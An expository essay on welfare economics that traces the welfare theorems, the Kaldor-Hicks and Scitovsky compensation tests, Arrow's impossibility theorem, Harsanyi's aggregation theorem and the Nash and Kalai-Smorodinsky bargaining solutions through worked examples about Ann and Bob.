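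Suppose instead that Bob dislikes variety, and that his satisfaction is the square of his loaves plus the square of his bottles. Ann's is still loaves times bottles. Giving Ann two of each and Bob eight of each is efficient, because Ann scores 4, Bob scores 128, and every other split that gives Ann at least 4 gives Bob less than 128. Ann will buy equal amounts only if a loaf and a bottle have the same price. But Bob would then want to swap all his wine for bread, because sixteen loaves would give him 256. Only ten loaves exist, so no set of prices can make this efficient split an equilibrium.

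Economies of scale cause a similar problem. At the efficient price of 1 a barrel, Pareto's waterworks never recovers its fixed costs, so a private firm would close it even if the town would be much worse off without it.

Neither theorem reduces the number of efficient outcomes. Without any transfer, Ann and Bob trade until they have five loaves and five bottles each. If the government first moves four bottles from Bob to Ann, her goods are worth 14 and his are worth 6. She then sells him one loaf for one bottle, which leaves her with seven of each good and him with three of each. Both outcomes are competitive and efficient, and a government that wants to choose between them has to decide what Ann and Bob should own before they trade.

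Oskar Lange, a Polish economist then in the United States, put this in mathematical form in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1942), which has the same title as Hicks's article. He described total welfare as a list of everyone's satisfactions and ranked such lists by dominance. To find the lists that no other dominates, he maximised one person's satisfaction while holding everyone else's at fixed levels. The resulting equations do not determine what those levels should be. The maximum satisfaction a poor man can reach depends on the level the economist has set for the rich man, and in a market economy, choosing the levels amounts to choosing how to distribute income.

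### Where the theorems came from

Enrico Barone, who had earlier objected to Pareto's sum of satisfactions, made the main contribution between Pareto and the 1930s. In a 1908 essay on a collectivist economy, he valued changes at market prices and argued that a ministry of production would have to solve the same equations as a competitive market. According to Blaug, he also used compensating payments to compare outcomes before Hicks and Kaldor did.

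The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics credits Abba Lerner in 1934, Lange in 1942 and Kenneth Arrow in 1951 with first stating and proving the first theorem rigorously. Lerner's article measured a firm's monopoly power by the gap between its price and its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, as a fraction of the price. When there is no gap, a customer pays what another unit costs to make.

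The second theorem grew out of the question of how railways and public utilities should set their prices. Harold Hotelling, an American statistician and economist, argued in 1938 that they should charge marginal cost and that taxes should cover any deficit. The waterworks would sell each barrel at 1, and taxpayers would pay the remaining 1,000. This is efficient only if the taxes do not distort what people do, so Hotelling needed a way to move money between people without changing their behaviour, as the second theorem also requires.

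In 1951 Arrow and Gérard Debreu, working separately, replaced the calculus of the earlier proofs with the geometry of convex sets. Their versions cover people who buy none of some goods, for whom the conditions requiring equal rates of substitution can fail. In 1954 they proved together that a competitive equilibrium exists under stated assumptions. The first theorem does not establish this, because it applies only if there is an equilibrium. According to Blaug, Arrow seems to have been the first to call the results the first and second optimality theorems, in 1963, and the labels were standard by about 1970.

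Many textbooks trace the first theorem back to *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Adam Smith wrote that someone who seeks only his own gain is "led by an invisible hand" to serve an end he did not intend. Feldman traces the theorem's philosophy to this passage, though he says Smith never stated the theorem rigorously or proved it. Blaug quotes Feldman's claim and calls it "deeply misleading". Smith used competition to mean rivalry between sellers who could undercut one another, but the theorem requires firms that take prices as given, an idea Blaug credits to Augustin Cournot in 1838. Smith also praised commercial society because it grew quickly and raised the living standards of the poor, a different merit from using existing resources efficiently. Blaug adds that the "invisible hand" appears only once in the book, in a passage about merchants who prefer to invest at home, and that Smith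 never used the phrase for the price system.

Blaug concedes that in the same chapter Smith comes close to saying that free competition maximises the value of domestic output. But maximising the value of output is not the same as reaching a Pareto-efficient outcome. Smith's argument supports competition, as the theorem does, but he did not have the theorem's definition of a good outcome or its assumptions about firms.

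### Lump-sum transfers

The redistribution in the second theorem must use *lump-sum transfers*, which are taxes and payments that a person can do nothing to change. Taking four bottles from Bob is a lump-sum tax if he loses them whatever he does. If the government instead takes half the wine he makes, he may make less, which would shrink the total supply. Hotelling thought taxes on land rent, inheritances and even annual income would qualify, but other economists immediately objected.

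According to Blaug, almost everyone who writes on welfare economics thinks that the need for lump-sum transfers makes the second theorem of little practical use. A government that wants to help people with low earning power must know who they are. It can observe their earnings, but people can change how much they earn. Asking people about their ability will not work either, since anyone who expects to be taxed more for high ability has a reason to hide it. A tax on everyone whose surname begins with a vowel would be hard to avoid, but voters would reject it and it would not help the poor. William Baumol called the theorem a "fairy tale". He argued that governments use transfers to correct outcomes they dislike, so people who foresee the correction have a reason to change their behavior, and the transfer is no longer lump-sum.

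Defenders of the theorem accept much of this. In a graduate textbook that Blaug quotes, Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green say that governments are unlikely ever to have the information needed for large lump-sum transfers. They still call the theorem "a very useful reference point". Blaug replies that a theorem so impractical cannot be a useful reference point. He suspects economists value it because it lets them discuss efficiency separately from fairness.

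His reply seems too strong, because the theorem helps to locate the difficulty. If tastes and technology are convex and people take prices as given, a conflict between efficiency and a fairer distribution must come from limits on what the government can observe or do, not from the use of markets as such. That is useful when designing a tax. But the theorem does not justify treating distribution as a problem that somebody else can solve later at no cost, as some of the textbooks that Blaug criticises do. One of them concludes that public provision of housing, education or medical care is unnecessary because redistributing income should be enough.

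### The Kaldor and Hicks tests

The theorems did not resolve Harrod's problem, because repealing the Corn Laws was not a Pareto improvement. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor, a Hungarian-born economist at the London School of Economics, proposed counting such a reform as an improvement if those who gained from it could fully compensate those who lost and still be better off. A new state passes *Kaldor's test* against an old one if some redistribution of what is available in the new state would be a Pareto improvement on the old one. Pareto had made a similar argument about compensation in 1894.

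Suppose, using invented figures, that repealing the Corn Laws is worth £150 a year to people who buy bread and costs landowners £100 a year in rent. A tax of £120 a year on the buyers, paid to the landowners, would leave the buyers £30 and the landowners £20 better off than before repeal. Repeal therefore passes Kaldor's test, whether or not Parliament collects the tax. Kaldor regarded whether to compensate the landowners as a political question on which economists had no special authority.

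Hicks adopted the test, but worried more about the losers. He wrote that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, and that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think the losers should always receive compensation, because whether they should was also a question of distribution with no generally acceptable answer. But he urged economists to consider every reform together with a measure to compensate the losers, and to count the cost of that measure. Since taxes and payments affect production, he expected economists would have to reject many reforms that offered only a small gain.

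The obvious objection is that compensation helps no one unless it is paid. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, give the example of a car sale. If a buyer values a car more than the dealer does, selling it at a suitable price benefits both. By Kaldor's reasoning, the state could take the car and give it to the buyer without payment, because the buyer could have paid. They also quote the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who saw no reason why people should consent to a harmful policy "in virtue of its potential to be something other than it is".

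The objection is right that a change can pass the test and still leave some people permanently worse off, so such a change lacks the unanimity that makes a Pareto improvement attractive. Kaldor could answer that he was only separating the size of the gain from the question of who should receive it. But this assumes that the size of the gain can be measured independently of who receives it, and in 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that this is not always possible.

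### Scitovsky's reversal

Scitovsky considered a change that increases the supply of one good and reduces the supply of another. He found cases in which both the change and its reversal pass Kaldor's test. In *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) retell a simple example that Coleman published in 1980. Ann and Bob share indivisible sacks of wheat and bales of cotton. We write (2, 0) for two sacks and no bales.

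| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| State x | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| State y | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| State y, if Bob gives Ann a bale | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| State x, if Ann gives Bob a sack | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Ann's ranking of bundles, from best to worst, is (1, 1), (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1). Bob's is (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0). Both most prefer having one of each good.

In the move from x to y, Ann loses a sack and Bob gains a bale. If Bob then gave Ann a bale, she would have (1, 1), which she prefers to the (2, 0) she had in x, and he would have (0, 1), as he did in x. This would be a Pareto improvement on x, so y passes the test against x.

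In a move from y back to x, Ann gains a sack and Bob loses a bale. If Ann then gave Bob a sack, Bob would have (1, 1), which he prefers to the (0, 2) he had in y, and Ann would have (1, 0), as in y. This would be a Pareto improvement on y, so x also passes the test against y. An economist who applied the test repeatedly would therefore recommend switching between x and y indefinitely.

Unlike dominance, Kaldor's test can produce such a cycle, because it compares one state as it is with the other after the most favourable redistribution. In y, Bob gains little from his second bale but Ann would gain a lot from it, so y looks better than x once we imagine him giving it to her. Likewise, x looks better than y once we imagine Ann giving Bob her second sack.

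Hicks later proposed another test. A change passes *Hicks's test* if the losers could not have bribed the gainers to give it up, that is, if no redistribution in the old state would be a Pareto improvement on the new one. Glick and Lozada show that a change passes Hicks's test exactly when the reverse change fails Kaldor's. In the example, both moves pass Kaldor's test, so both fail Hicks's. An economist who used Hicks's test would therefore advise Ann and Bob to stay in whichever state they were already in, x or y.

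### Two stricter tests

Scitovsky proposed a *two-way test*, under which y is better than x only if y passes Kaldor's test against x and x does not pass it against y. This prevents two states from each being ranked better than the other, but leaves some pairs unranked, including x and y in the example.

The test can also rank states in a circle when there are more than two. Glick and Lozada cite work by W. M. Gorman and Kotaro Suzumura on four states in which the second beats the first, the third beats the second, the fourth beats the third and the first beats the fourth. A government that applied the test to one reform at a time could approve every reform and end up back where it started.

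Paul Samuelson objected that Scitovsky still gave too much importance to how people happened to share the goods in each state. Of two states that differ only in who owns the goods, one can pass the two-way test against the old state while the other fails. Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, instead compared everything that people could achieve in one state with everything they could achieve in the other. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains his test using the *utility frontier*, the Pareto front of all the ways to redistribute a state's goods. Under *Samuelson's test*, y is better than x only if y's frontier lies entirely outside x's, so that people could improve in y on anything they could achieve in x.

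To apply this to Ann and Bob, give each person's favourite bundle a score of 4, the next 3, then 2 and 1. The scores only record each person's order of preference. These are the ways to divide the goods so that each of them gets one of the ranked bundles:

| Goods available | Scores for Ann and Bob |
|---|---|
| State x: two sacks, one bale | (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 4) |
| State y: one sack, two bales | (4, 2), (2, 3), (1, 4) |

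The goods in y allow (4, 2), which dominates (4, 1) and (3, 2). The goods in x allow (2, 4), which dominates (2, 3) and (1, 4). The frontiers cross, so neither state passes Samuelson's test against the other. Which set of goods is better depends on whether Ann or Bob is to do well.

Samuelson's test is consistent, but few real reforms are likely to pass it. It also requires an economist to know what people would choose under every possible distribution, which market data do not show. Samuelson asked whether a rise in national income proves that society is better off. A similar inference works for one person. If Ann could still afford her old bundle at the new prices and chose a different one, she must prefer the new one. But Ann and Bob's combined purchases can be worth more at the new prices than their old purchases would be without showing that one frontier lies outside the other. Total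 consumption could measure welfare if a government always redistributed it in the best way. *Individual Well Being and Social Welfare* rejects that assumption as unrealistic, because governments cannot redistribute wealth at will through lump-sum transfers.

A change can pass all of these tests while leaving someone with nothing. Suppose Ann and Bob each have five slices of a ten-slice cake, and a reform replaces it with a twelve-slice cake that goes entirely to Ann. The reform passes Kaldor's test because the new cake could be split to give them six slices each. It passes Scitovsky's because no division of ten slices would leave Ann as well off as she is with twelve. It passes Samuelson's because, for any division of ten slices, some division of twelve would give both of them more. But Ann gains seven slices and Bob loses all five of his, so the two outcomes are incomparable by Pareto's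 own test.

### Do reversals matter in practice?

Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to assess roads, dams and regulations, largely applies Kaldor's test in monetary terms. Analysts estimate the most each gainer would pay for a project and the least each loser would accept as compensation, and recommend the project if the gains add up to more than the losses. Critics have used Scitovsky's result against the whole method. The legal scholar Richard Markovits argued in 2008 that a test of efficiency cannot be valid if both a policy and its repeal pass it.

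Just and colleagues answer that reversals require unusual conditions. Suppose a project changes the supply of some good, and people pay or receive compensation in another good. For each person i, let Pᵢ be the most they would pay for the project once it exists, and let Aᵢ be the least they would accept to go without it. Both numbers are negative for losers. The project passes Kaldor's test if the Pᵢ add up to more than zero, and reversing it passes if the Aᵢ add up to less than zero. But if people want more of the good as they become richer, as with most goods, Aᵢ is at least as large as Pᵢ for everybody. The Aᵢ then add up to at least as much as the Pᵢ, so the project and its reversal cannot both pass. A reversal needs an inferior good, one that people want less of as they become richer.

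Reversals can also occur when a project increases the economy's capacity to produce one good but reduces its capacity to produce another. Just and colleagues consider this rare, because new technology usually adds possibilities without removing any. They also object that Coleman's example leaves out better options. If an acre can grow either a sack of wheat or a bale of cotton, Ann and Bob can move directly from x to the state in which Ann has a sack and a bale and Bob has a bale. That state dominates x, and any move from that state back to x's goods would fail the test. A reversal also cannot happen if the gainers actually pay the compensation.

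Their proof does not rule out the opposite problem, in which neither the change nor its reversal passes the test. Suppose a village would pay £60,000 for a park but would want £120,000 to give up one it already had, and a developer would gain £100,000 from building flats on the site. The developer could not compensate the village for losing an existing park, and the village could not compensate the developer for losing existing flats, so the test recommends keeping whichever is already there, even though the park is a normal good.

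Adding up gains and losses in money causes further trouble when a policy changes prices. In 1974 Robin Boadway compared two efficient ways of dividing the same goods, each with its own market prices. His result, described in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, is that a move in either direction can appear to bring a net gain. At the new prices, everyone's old bundles would together cost as much as the new ones, because the total quantities are the same. But people can usually get back to their old level of satisfaction for less, by buying more of whatever has become relatively cheap. So the most that the gainers would pay exceeds what the losers would need, and the same is true of the move back. Yet both divisions are efficient, so no redistribution of the goods could turn either move into a Pareto improvement.

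The problem disappears if relative prices stay the same, an assumption the dictionary describes as standard in cost-benefit studies. The assumption is reasonable for a footbridge, but harder to defend for a reform like the repeal of the Corn Laws, whose purpose was to change the price of bread.

How often reversals happen is still unclear. Glick and Lozada draw four combinations of tastes, find that Kaldor's and Hicks's tests conflict in three of them, and see no reason to think the fourth is more likely than the others. But their diagrams do not show how often actual policies cause reversals. Just and colleagues give conditions under which reversals cannot occur, and do not measure how many projects meet them. Even the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, who wrote in 1999 that the possibility of reversals "haunts the entire project", thought it was a mistake to conclude that government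 agencies should not use cost-benefit analysis.

A more common difficulty is that how much people will pay depends on how much they have. Glick and Lozada imagine wealthy motorists and poor pedestrians who both want the right of way at a crossing. The motorists would pay more, so under Kaldor's test they should have it, and the pedestrians receive nothing in return. In 1950 Ian Little, a British economist, pointed out that a change could pass the test if it made the richest man in England £1 billion richer and each of the million poorest people £900 poorer, since he could repay their £900 million and keep the rest. Little wanted economists to use Scitovsky's two-way test and also to require that the change not make the distribution of welfare worse. He accepted that what counts as worse is a value judgement.

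## Welfare functions, bargaining and impossibility theorems, 1938 to 1975

Economists devised compensation tests to extend Pareto's ranking without deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. From 1938, other economists looked for explicit principles for choosing among efficient outcomes. Some wrote a formula for the welfare of society as a whole. Others listed conditions that any acceptable choice should meet and worked out which rules, if any, met them all.

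### The Bergson-Samuelson welfare function

Abram Bergson, a young Harvard economist, introduced the social welfare function in an article he signed "A. Burk". *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics* (Bergson, 1938) compared the conditions for maximum welfare that Lerner, Pareto, Barone and the Cambridge economists had used. Bergson's aim, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Social welfare function*, was "to state in precise form the value judgments" behind them. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947.

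A *social welfare function* of this kind gives every state of society a number, and the larger number marks the better state. If only people's satisfaction matters, it has the form

W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where Uᵢ is the satisfaction of person i. Bergson also assumed that W rises when one person becomes better off and everybody else stays the same. Any state that dominates another then has a higher W, so the function agrees with Pareto's test wherever that test gives an answer. Unlike the test, it also ranks all the other pairs.

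The government weights that Pareto proposed in 1913 fit this scheme. His M₁ is the rate at which W rises with the first person's satisfaction.

Here are the six policies from the first example again, with three possible welfare functions:

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
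| D | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 3 |

The sum and the product are both largest at D, and the smaller score is largest at C. If Bob's score counts twice, the weighted sum is largest at A, with 19. All of these rank B above F, as they must. But the product and the smaller score also rank F above A, even though A is efficient and F is not. (The smaller score needs a tie-break to respect Pareto's test fully, since (5, 6) dominates (5, 5) and has the same minimum.)

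Bergson did not say which welfare function to use or who should choose it. He allowed any function that rises with each person's satisfaction, so for almost any efficient policy somebody can find a function under which it is best. A welfare function is useful in an argument about policy because it makes a value judgement explicit, but someone still has to make that judgement.

Economists cannot easily do without a social welfare function. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) gave the example of a tax on a single good. Abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income could benefit everyone, but many different redistributions would do so, and society needs some way of choosing among them before it can change anything. Arrow also saw no reason to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless the existing state of affairs has some special ethical standing. He asked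 whether society could derive a ranking of the alternatives from the rankings of its members.

### Arrow's conditions

Majority voting is the natural first way to try to combine individual rankings into a collective one. Suppose three voters rank three options as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The majority preference is cyclic, so no option is best. The Marquis de Condorcet found this paradox in 1785. Arrow noticed that Kaldor's compensation test had a similar defect and set out to show that the problem was general.

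He looked for a rule that takes everybody's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for society. The result has to be a complete ordering: society must prefer one of any two options or find them equally good, and there can be no circles. His 1950 version adds five conditions:

1. The rule works for every admissible set of individual rankings, and the admissible sets are sufficiently varied.
2. If society prefers x to y, and x then rises or stays level in everyone's ranking while nothing else changes, society still prefers x to y.
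3. Society's choice from a set of options depends only on how people rank those options. Arrow called this the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
4. No preference is imposed in advance. For any x and y, there are some individual rankings that would lead society to prefer x to y.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always adopts, whatever anyone else wants.

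Arrow derived the Pareto principle from the conditions on the list, so it isn't listed separately. By condition 4, some set of rankings leads society to prefer x to y. If x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking, society still prefers x to y by condition 2, and now everybody does too. By condition 3, society's choice between x and y depends only on how people rank those two, so society prefers x to y whenever everybody does.

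Arrow restated the conditions in 1963, in the second edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. In the form that is now standard, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, the Pareto principle replaces conditions 2 and 4:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule accepts every logically possible list of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete ranking without circles, though it may contain ties.
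- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- *Independence*: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no dictator.

*Arrow's theorem* is that when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

### Why the theorem holds

With two people, Ann and Bob, the proof is short.

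1. Suppose that Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and society sides with Ann. By independence, society sides with her whenever the two of them disagree about x and y in this way.
2. Let Ann rank the options x, y, z and Bob rank them y, z, x. Society puts x above y, by step 1, and y above z, because both people do. To avoid a circle it must put x above z. But only Ann prefers x to z, so by independence she now gets her way on that pair as well, whenever Bob disagrees. Repeating the argument with other rankings extends her power to every pair.
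3. Let Ann rank the options x, z, y, and let Bob put z first and the other two below it in any order. Society puts x above z, because Ann gets her way, and z above y, because both agree. So it puts x above y, whatever Bob thinks about that pair. Ann is a dictator.
4. The same argument would make Bob a dictator if society ever sided with him. To avoid both, society must call any two options equally good whenever Ann and Bob disagree about them. Now let Ann rank the options x, y, z and Bob rank them z, x, y. They disagree about y and z, and about x and z, so society finds z as good as y and as good as x. Then x and y must be equally good. But both people prefer x to y, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

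With more people, a similar argument applies to groups. If a group can always get its way against everyone else, some smaller group within it can too. Repeating this step leaves one person who can always get their way.

The proof relies heavily on independence. Arrow defended the condition with an example of a voting method that clubs often use, in which a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y withdraws and the remaining three are scored from 3 down to 1, x and z tie on 7, although every voter ranked y below x. Arrow found this unreasonable. In a related example, a candidate dies after the poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example doesn't quite fit the condition, because a death changes the available options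 but not people's preferences, and Arrow's condition is about changes in preferences.

Arrow's independence condition also prevents a rule from considering how many options a person ranks between x and y. If Ann ranks five options between them and Bob ranks x just below y, many people would want to treat this as evidence that the choice matters more to Ann. Arrow thought it was right to exclude this evidence because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

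Arrow showed that once there are two goods, his impossibility theorem still holds even if the domain is restricted to selfish preferences. If Ann and Bob are selfish and have only one cake to divide, everyone knows in advance how each will rank the divisions, and a rule has to handle only those rankings. But suppose there are two goods, with ten units of each, and Ann gets five of the first and one of the second, or four and two, or three and three, with Bob receiving the rest. Even if both are selfish and always want more, each might rank these three divisions in any order, so Arrow's proof still applies.

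### How Pareto's ranking escapes

Pareto's ranking meets every condition except completeness, because it leaves pairs such as B and D unranked. It works for any set of preferences, follows unanimous ones, compares two options using only people's preferences between them, has no dictator, and never forms a cycle.

Treating the unranked pairs as ties does not solve this problem. Pareto's ranking does not rank A against B, or A against F. If we treat both pairs as ties, then B and F should be equally good, but B dominates F.

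Some economists accepted such ties, as long as strict preferences never form a circle. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist, showed in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions are compatible under this relaxation, though he did not find the resulting rule attractive. Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule of this kind has an oligarchy, a group whose members can each veto any strict social preference and who get their way when they all agree. If we treat the pairs that Pareto's ranking leaves unranked as ties, everybody belongs to the oligarchy. Ann can then block any reform that hurts her, however much it would help everyone else, which strongly protects existing arrangements.

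Economists also disagreed about whether Arrow had refuted Bergson. According to *The death of welfare economics* (Igersheim, 2019), Arrow maintained from the start that his result had devastating consequences for the Bergson-Samuelson function. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, however, notes that Arrow's function and Bergson's are related but not identical. Bergson's ranks states of society for people whose tastes are given, while Arrow's is a method for producing such a ranking whatever their tastes are, or, as he put it, for choosing which function of Bergson's type to apply.

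Ian Little argued in 1952 that the social ranking for one set of individual tastes need not be related to the ranking for another. When tastes change, he wrote, there is "a new world and a new order". Arrow's independence condition requires such a relation, so his theorem doesn't apply to someone who rejects that condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) likewise set out to rebut the view that Arrow's theorem had discredited Bergson's welfare function.

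Little and his allies seem to be right about the logic. The product of Ann's and Bob's scores is a valid welfare function for the six policies, and no theorem rules it out. But this doesn't answer the earlier objection, since someone who prefers the sum or the smaller score can defend that choice in the same way. Arrow's result rules out the attractive idea that a welfare function can come from people's rankings alone.

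### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist, used more information about each person by considering their choices among risks. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s how to measure preferences from such choices. Suppose Ann's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a quiet week at home and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the week at home has a utility of 0.7. If her choices meet the consistency conditions known as the axioms of expected utility theory, she ranks all lotteries by their average utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes are not.

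Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this to a whole society. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem with three conditions:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- So does the overall ranking, which orders lotteries from better to worse for society.
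- If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if someone also finds it better, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

The table shows how such mild conditions can produce such a specific formula. If the scores are utilities of this kind, policy C gives Ann and Bob 5 each. A coin toss between A and E gives each of them an even chance of 1 or 9, which is also 5 on average. Both are indifferent between C and the coin toss, so by the third condition the two are equally good overall. By the second condition, the coin toss is worth the average of A and E, so C must be worth that average too. Multiplying the two scores breaks this rule, because it gives 25 for C and 9 for both A and E. Taking the smaller score also breaks it, because it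 gives 5 for C and 1 for both A and E. Every weighted sum satisfies it. If Ann's weight is a and Bob's is b, A is worth a + 9b and E is worth 9a + b, and their average is 5a + 5b, the value of C.

In general, the third condition makes overall value depend only on individual utilities, and the second makes it average over lotteries as they do. Only weighted sums of the utilities have both properties, apart from an added constant, which does not affect the ranking. The last part of the third condition ensures that the weights can be positive.

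Someone who cares about equality may reject the initial comparison and say that C is better, even though neither Ann nor Bob prefers it. The coin toss is fair beforehand, but it always ends with one person at 9 and the other at 1, while C leaves both at 5. This position requires giving up the Pareto condition for lotteries, but not for choices where Ann and Bob know what they will get.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's formula is not utilitarian. Harsanyi regarded his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest total well-being. But his utilities represent how people choose among lotteries, and he had not shown that they also measure how well people's lives go. Suppose that Ann's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their well-being, because both are cautious about risk. If both have a well-being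 of 16, the sum of utilities is 4 + 4 = 8. If one has 36 and the other has 1, the sum is 6 + 1 = 7. Harsanyi's formula therefore favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is larger in the unequal one, at 37 against 32.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the objection assumes a more definite idea of well-being than anyone had. Before decision theory, utilitarians said that one gain was twice another without defining what that meant, and several scales fitted what they said. Harsanyi proposed one scale and proved that overall good is a sum on that scale. She therefore thinks the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

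This may justify the name "utilitarianism", but the square-root example still matters for policy because it shows that, under Harsanyi's conditions, society's priority for the worse off must match individuals' caution about their own risks. Anyone who thinks these are separate questions has a reason to doubt one of the conditions, however "well-being" is defined.

Greaves accepts that the weights raise another problem. Each person's scale comes only from that person's choices, so nothing links Ann's unit to Bob's. Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that some set of weights represents the overall ranking, but somebody has to compare Ann's gains with Bob's to decide what that ranking should be.

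### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash, a mathematician at Princeton, found a way to select an efficient outcome without comparing people's utilities. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) returned to Edgeworth's two traders and asked how much each should expect to gain. He assumed that both are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. If they cannot agree, the result is a fixed outcome, the *disagreement point*, which he set at zero on both traders' utility scales.

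The set S of available utility pairs must be convex, so that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this, since a coin toss between two deals gives each trader the average of the two utilities. S must also be bounded and include its boundary. Nash then required four things of the solution:

- *Efficiency*: the traders never settle on a deal if another would be better for both.
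- *Symmetry*: if S looks the same when the traders swap places, they gain equally.
- *Independence*: if the traders would choose a certain deal from a large set, and some of the other deals become unavailable, they still choose it.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one trader's utilities by a positive number does not change which deal they choose. Nash did not list this separately, because he treated the scales as arbitrary throughout.

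The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes u₁u₂, the product of the traders' gains. The proof takes three steps.

1. Find the deal with the largest product, and rescale both utilities so that it becomes the point (1, 1).
2. No point in S now has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. If one did, then by convexity the traders could move from (1, 1) a short way towards it. A small move that changes their gains by s and t changes the product by about s + t, which would be positive, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product.
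3. So S fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the traders and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). All of S lies inside the square and (1, 1) is in S, so by independence it is the solution for S too.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. If the two had money and valued it in proportion to the amount, maximizing the product would give them equal profits.

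The formula also picks out one split in the bread-and-wine trade, if the square root of loaves times bottles measures each trader's utility for risky choices. Ann and Bob each start with a utility of 4, and their utilities add up to 10 in every efficient split. The product of their gains, (u₁ − 4)(u₂ − 4), is largest when both have a utility of 5, which means five loaves and five bottles each. Edgeworth needed an unlimited number of traders to reach that split, while Nash reached it with two, but only by assuming that they bargain equally well and follow his other conditions.

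The formula measures gains from the disagreement point, so it favours whoever has less to lose if bargaining fails. If Ann had another buyer waiting, her disagreement utility would rise, and so would her share. This makes sense as a prediction about bargaining but is harder to accept as a principle of fairness, since a poor worker who cannot afford to turn down a job offer would be entitled only to a low wage.

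### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Critics of Nash concentrated on independence. Suppose that Ann and Bob can reach utilities of (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), along with any lottery among these and the disagreement point (0, 0). Nash's formula gives them 75 each. Now suppose that (100, 70) becomes available. For any given utility for Ann, Bob's highest possible utility is now at least as large as before. Yet Nash's formula now selects (100, 70), because the product of the utilities is 7,000 there and only 5,625 at (75, 75), so Bob's utility falls by 5.

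Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced independence with *monotonicity*. Under monotonicity, if the available set grows so that Bob can have at least as much as before at every level of Ann's utility, and the most Ann can get stays the same, then Bob must not end up with less.

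Their solution uses each person's best possible result, m₁ for Ann and m₂ for Bob. With disagreement at zero, the traders choose the efficient point where

u₁/m₁ = u₂/m₂,

so that each gets the same fraction of the most they could hope for. In the example both maxima are 100, before and after the change. Bob's utility rises from 75 to about 76.9, and so does Ann's.

To see why monotonicity leads to this rule, suppose the utilities are rescaled so that both maxima are 1, and let (k, k) be the efficient point where the two are equal. The smaller set containing only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and the lotteries among them is symmetric, so its solution is (k, k). The full set has the same maxima and, if people can always accept less than they might have had, contains all these points. By monotonicity, Ann and Bob each get at least k in the full set. Since (k, k) is efficient, neither can get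 more than k without the other getting less, so (k, k) is also the solution for the full set.

With disagreement at (0, 0), Nash's product for the policies in the table is largest at D, with 32, ahead of 28 for B and 25 for C. Each person's maximum is 9, so the proportional rule selects C, where both get five-ninths of that maximum. Doubling all of Ann's scores doubles every product, so Nash's choice stays the same. The proportional choice also stays the same, because Ann's maximum doubles too.

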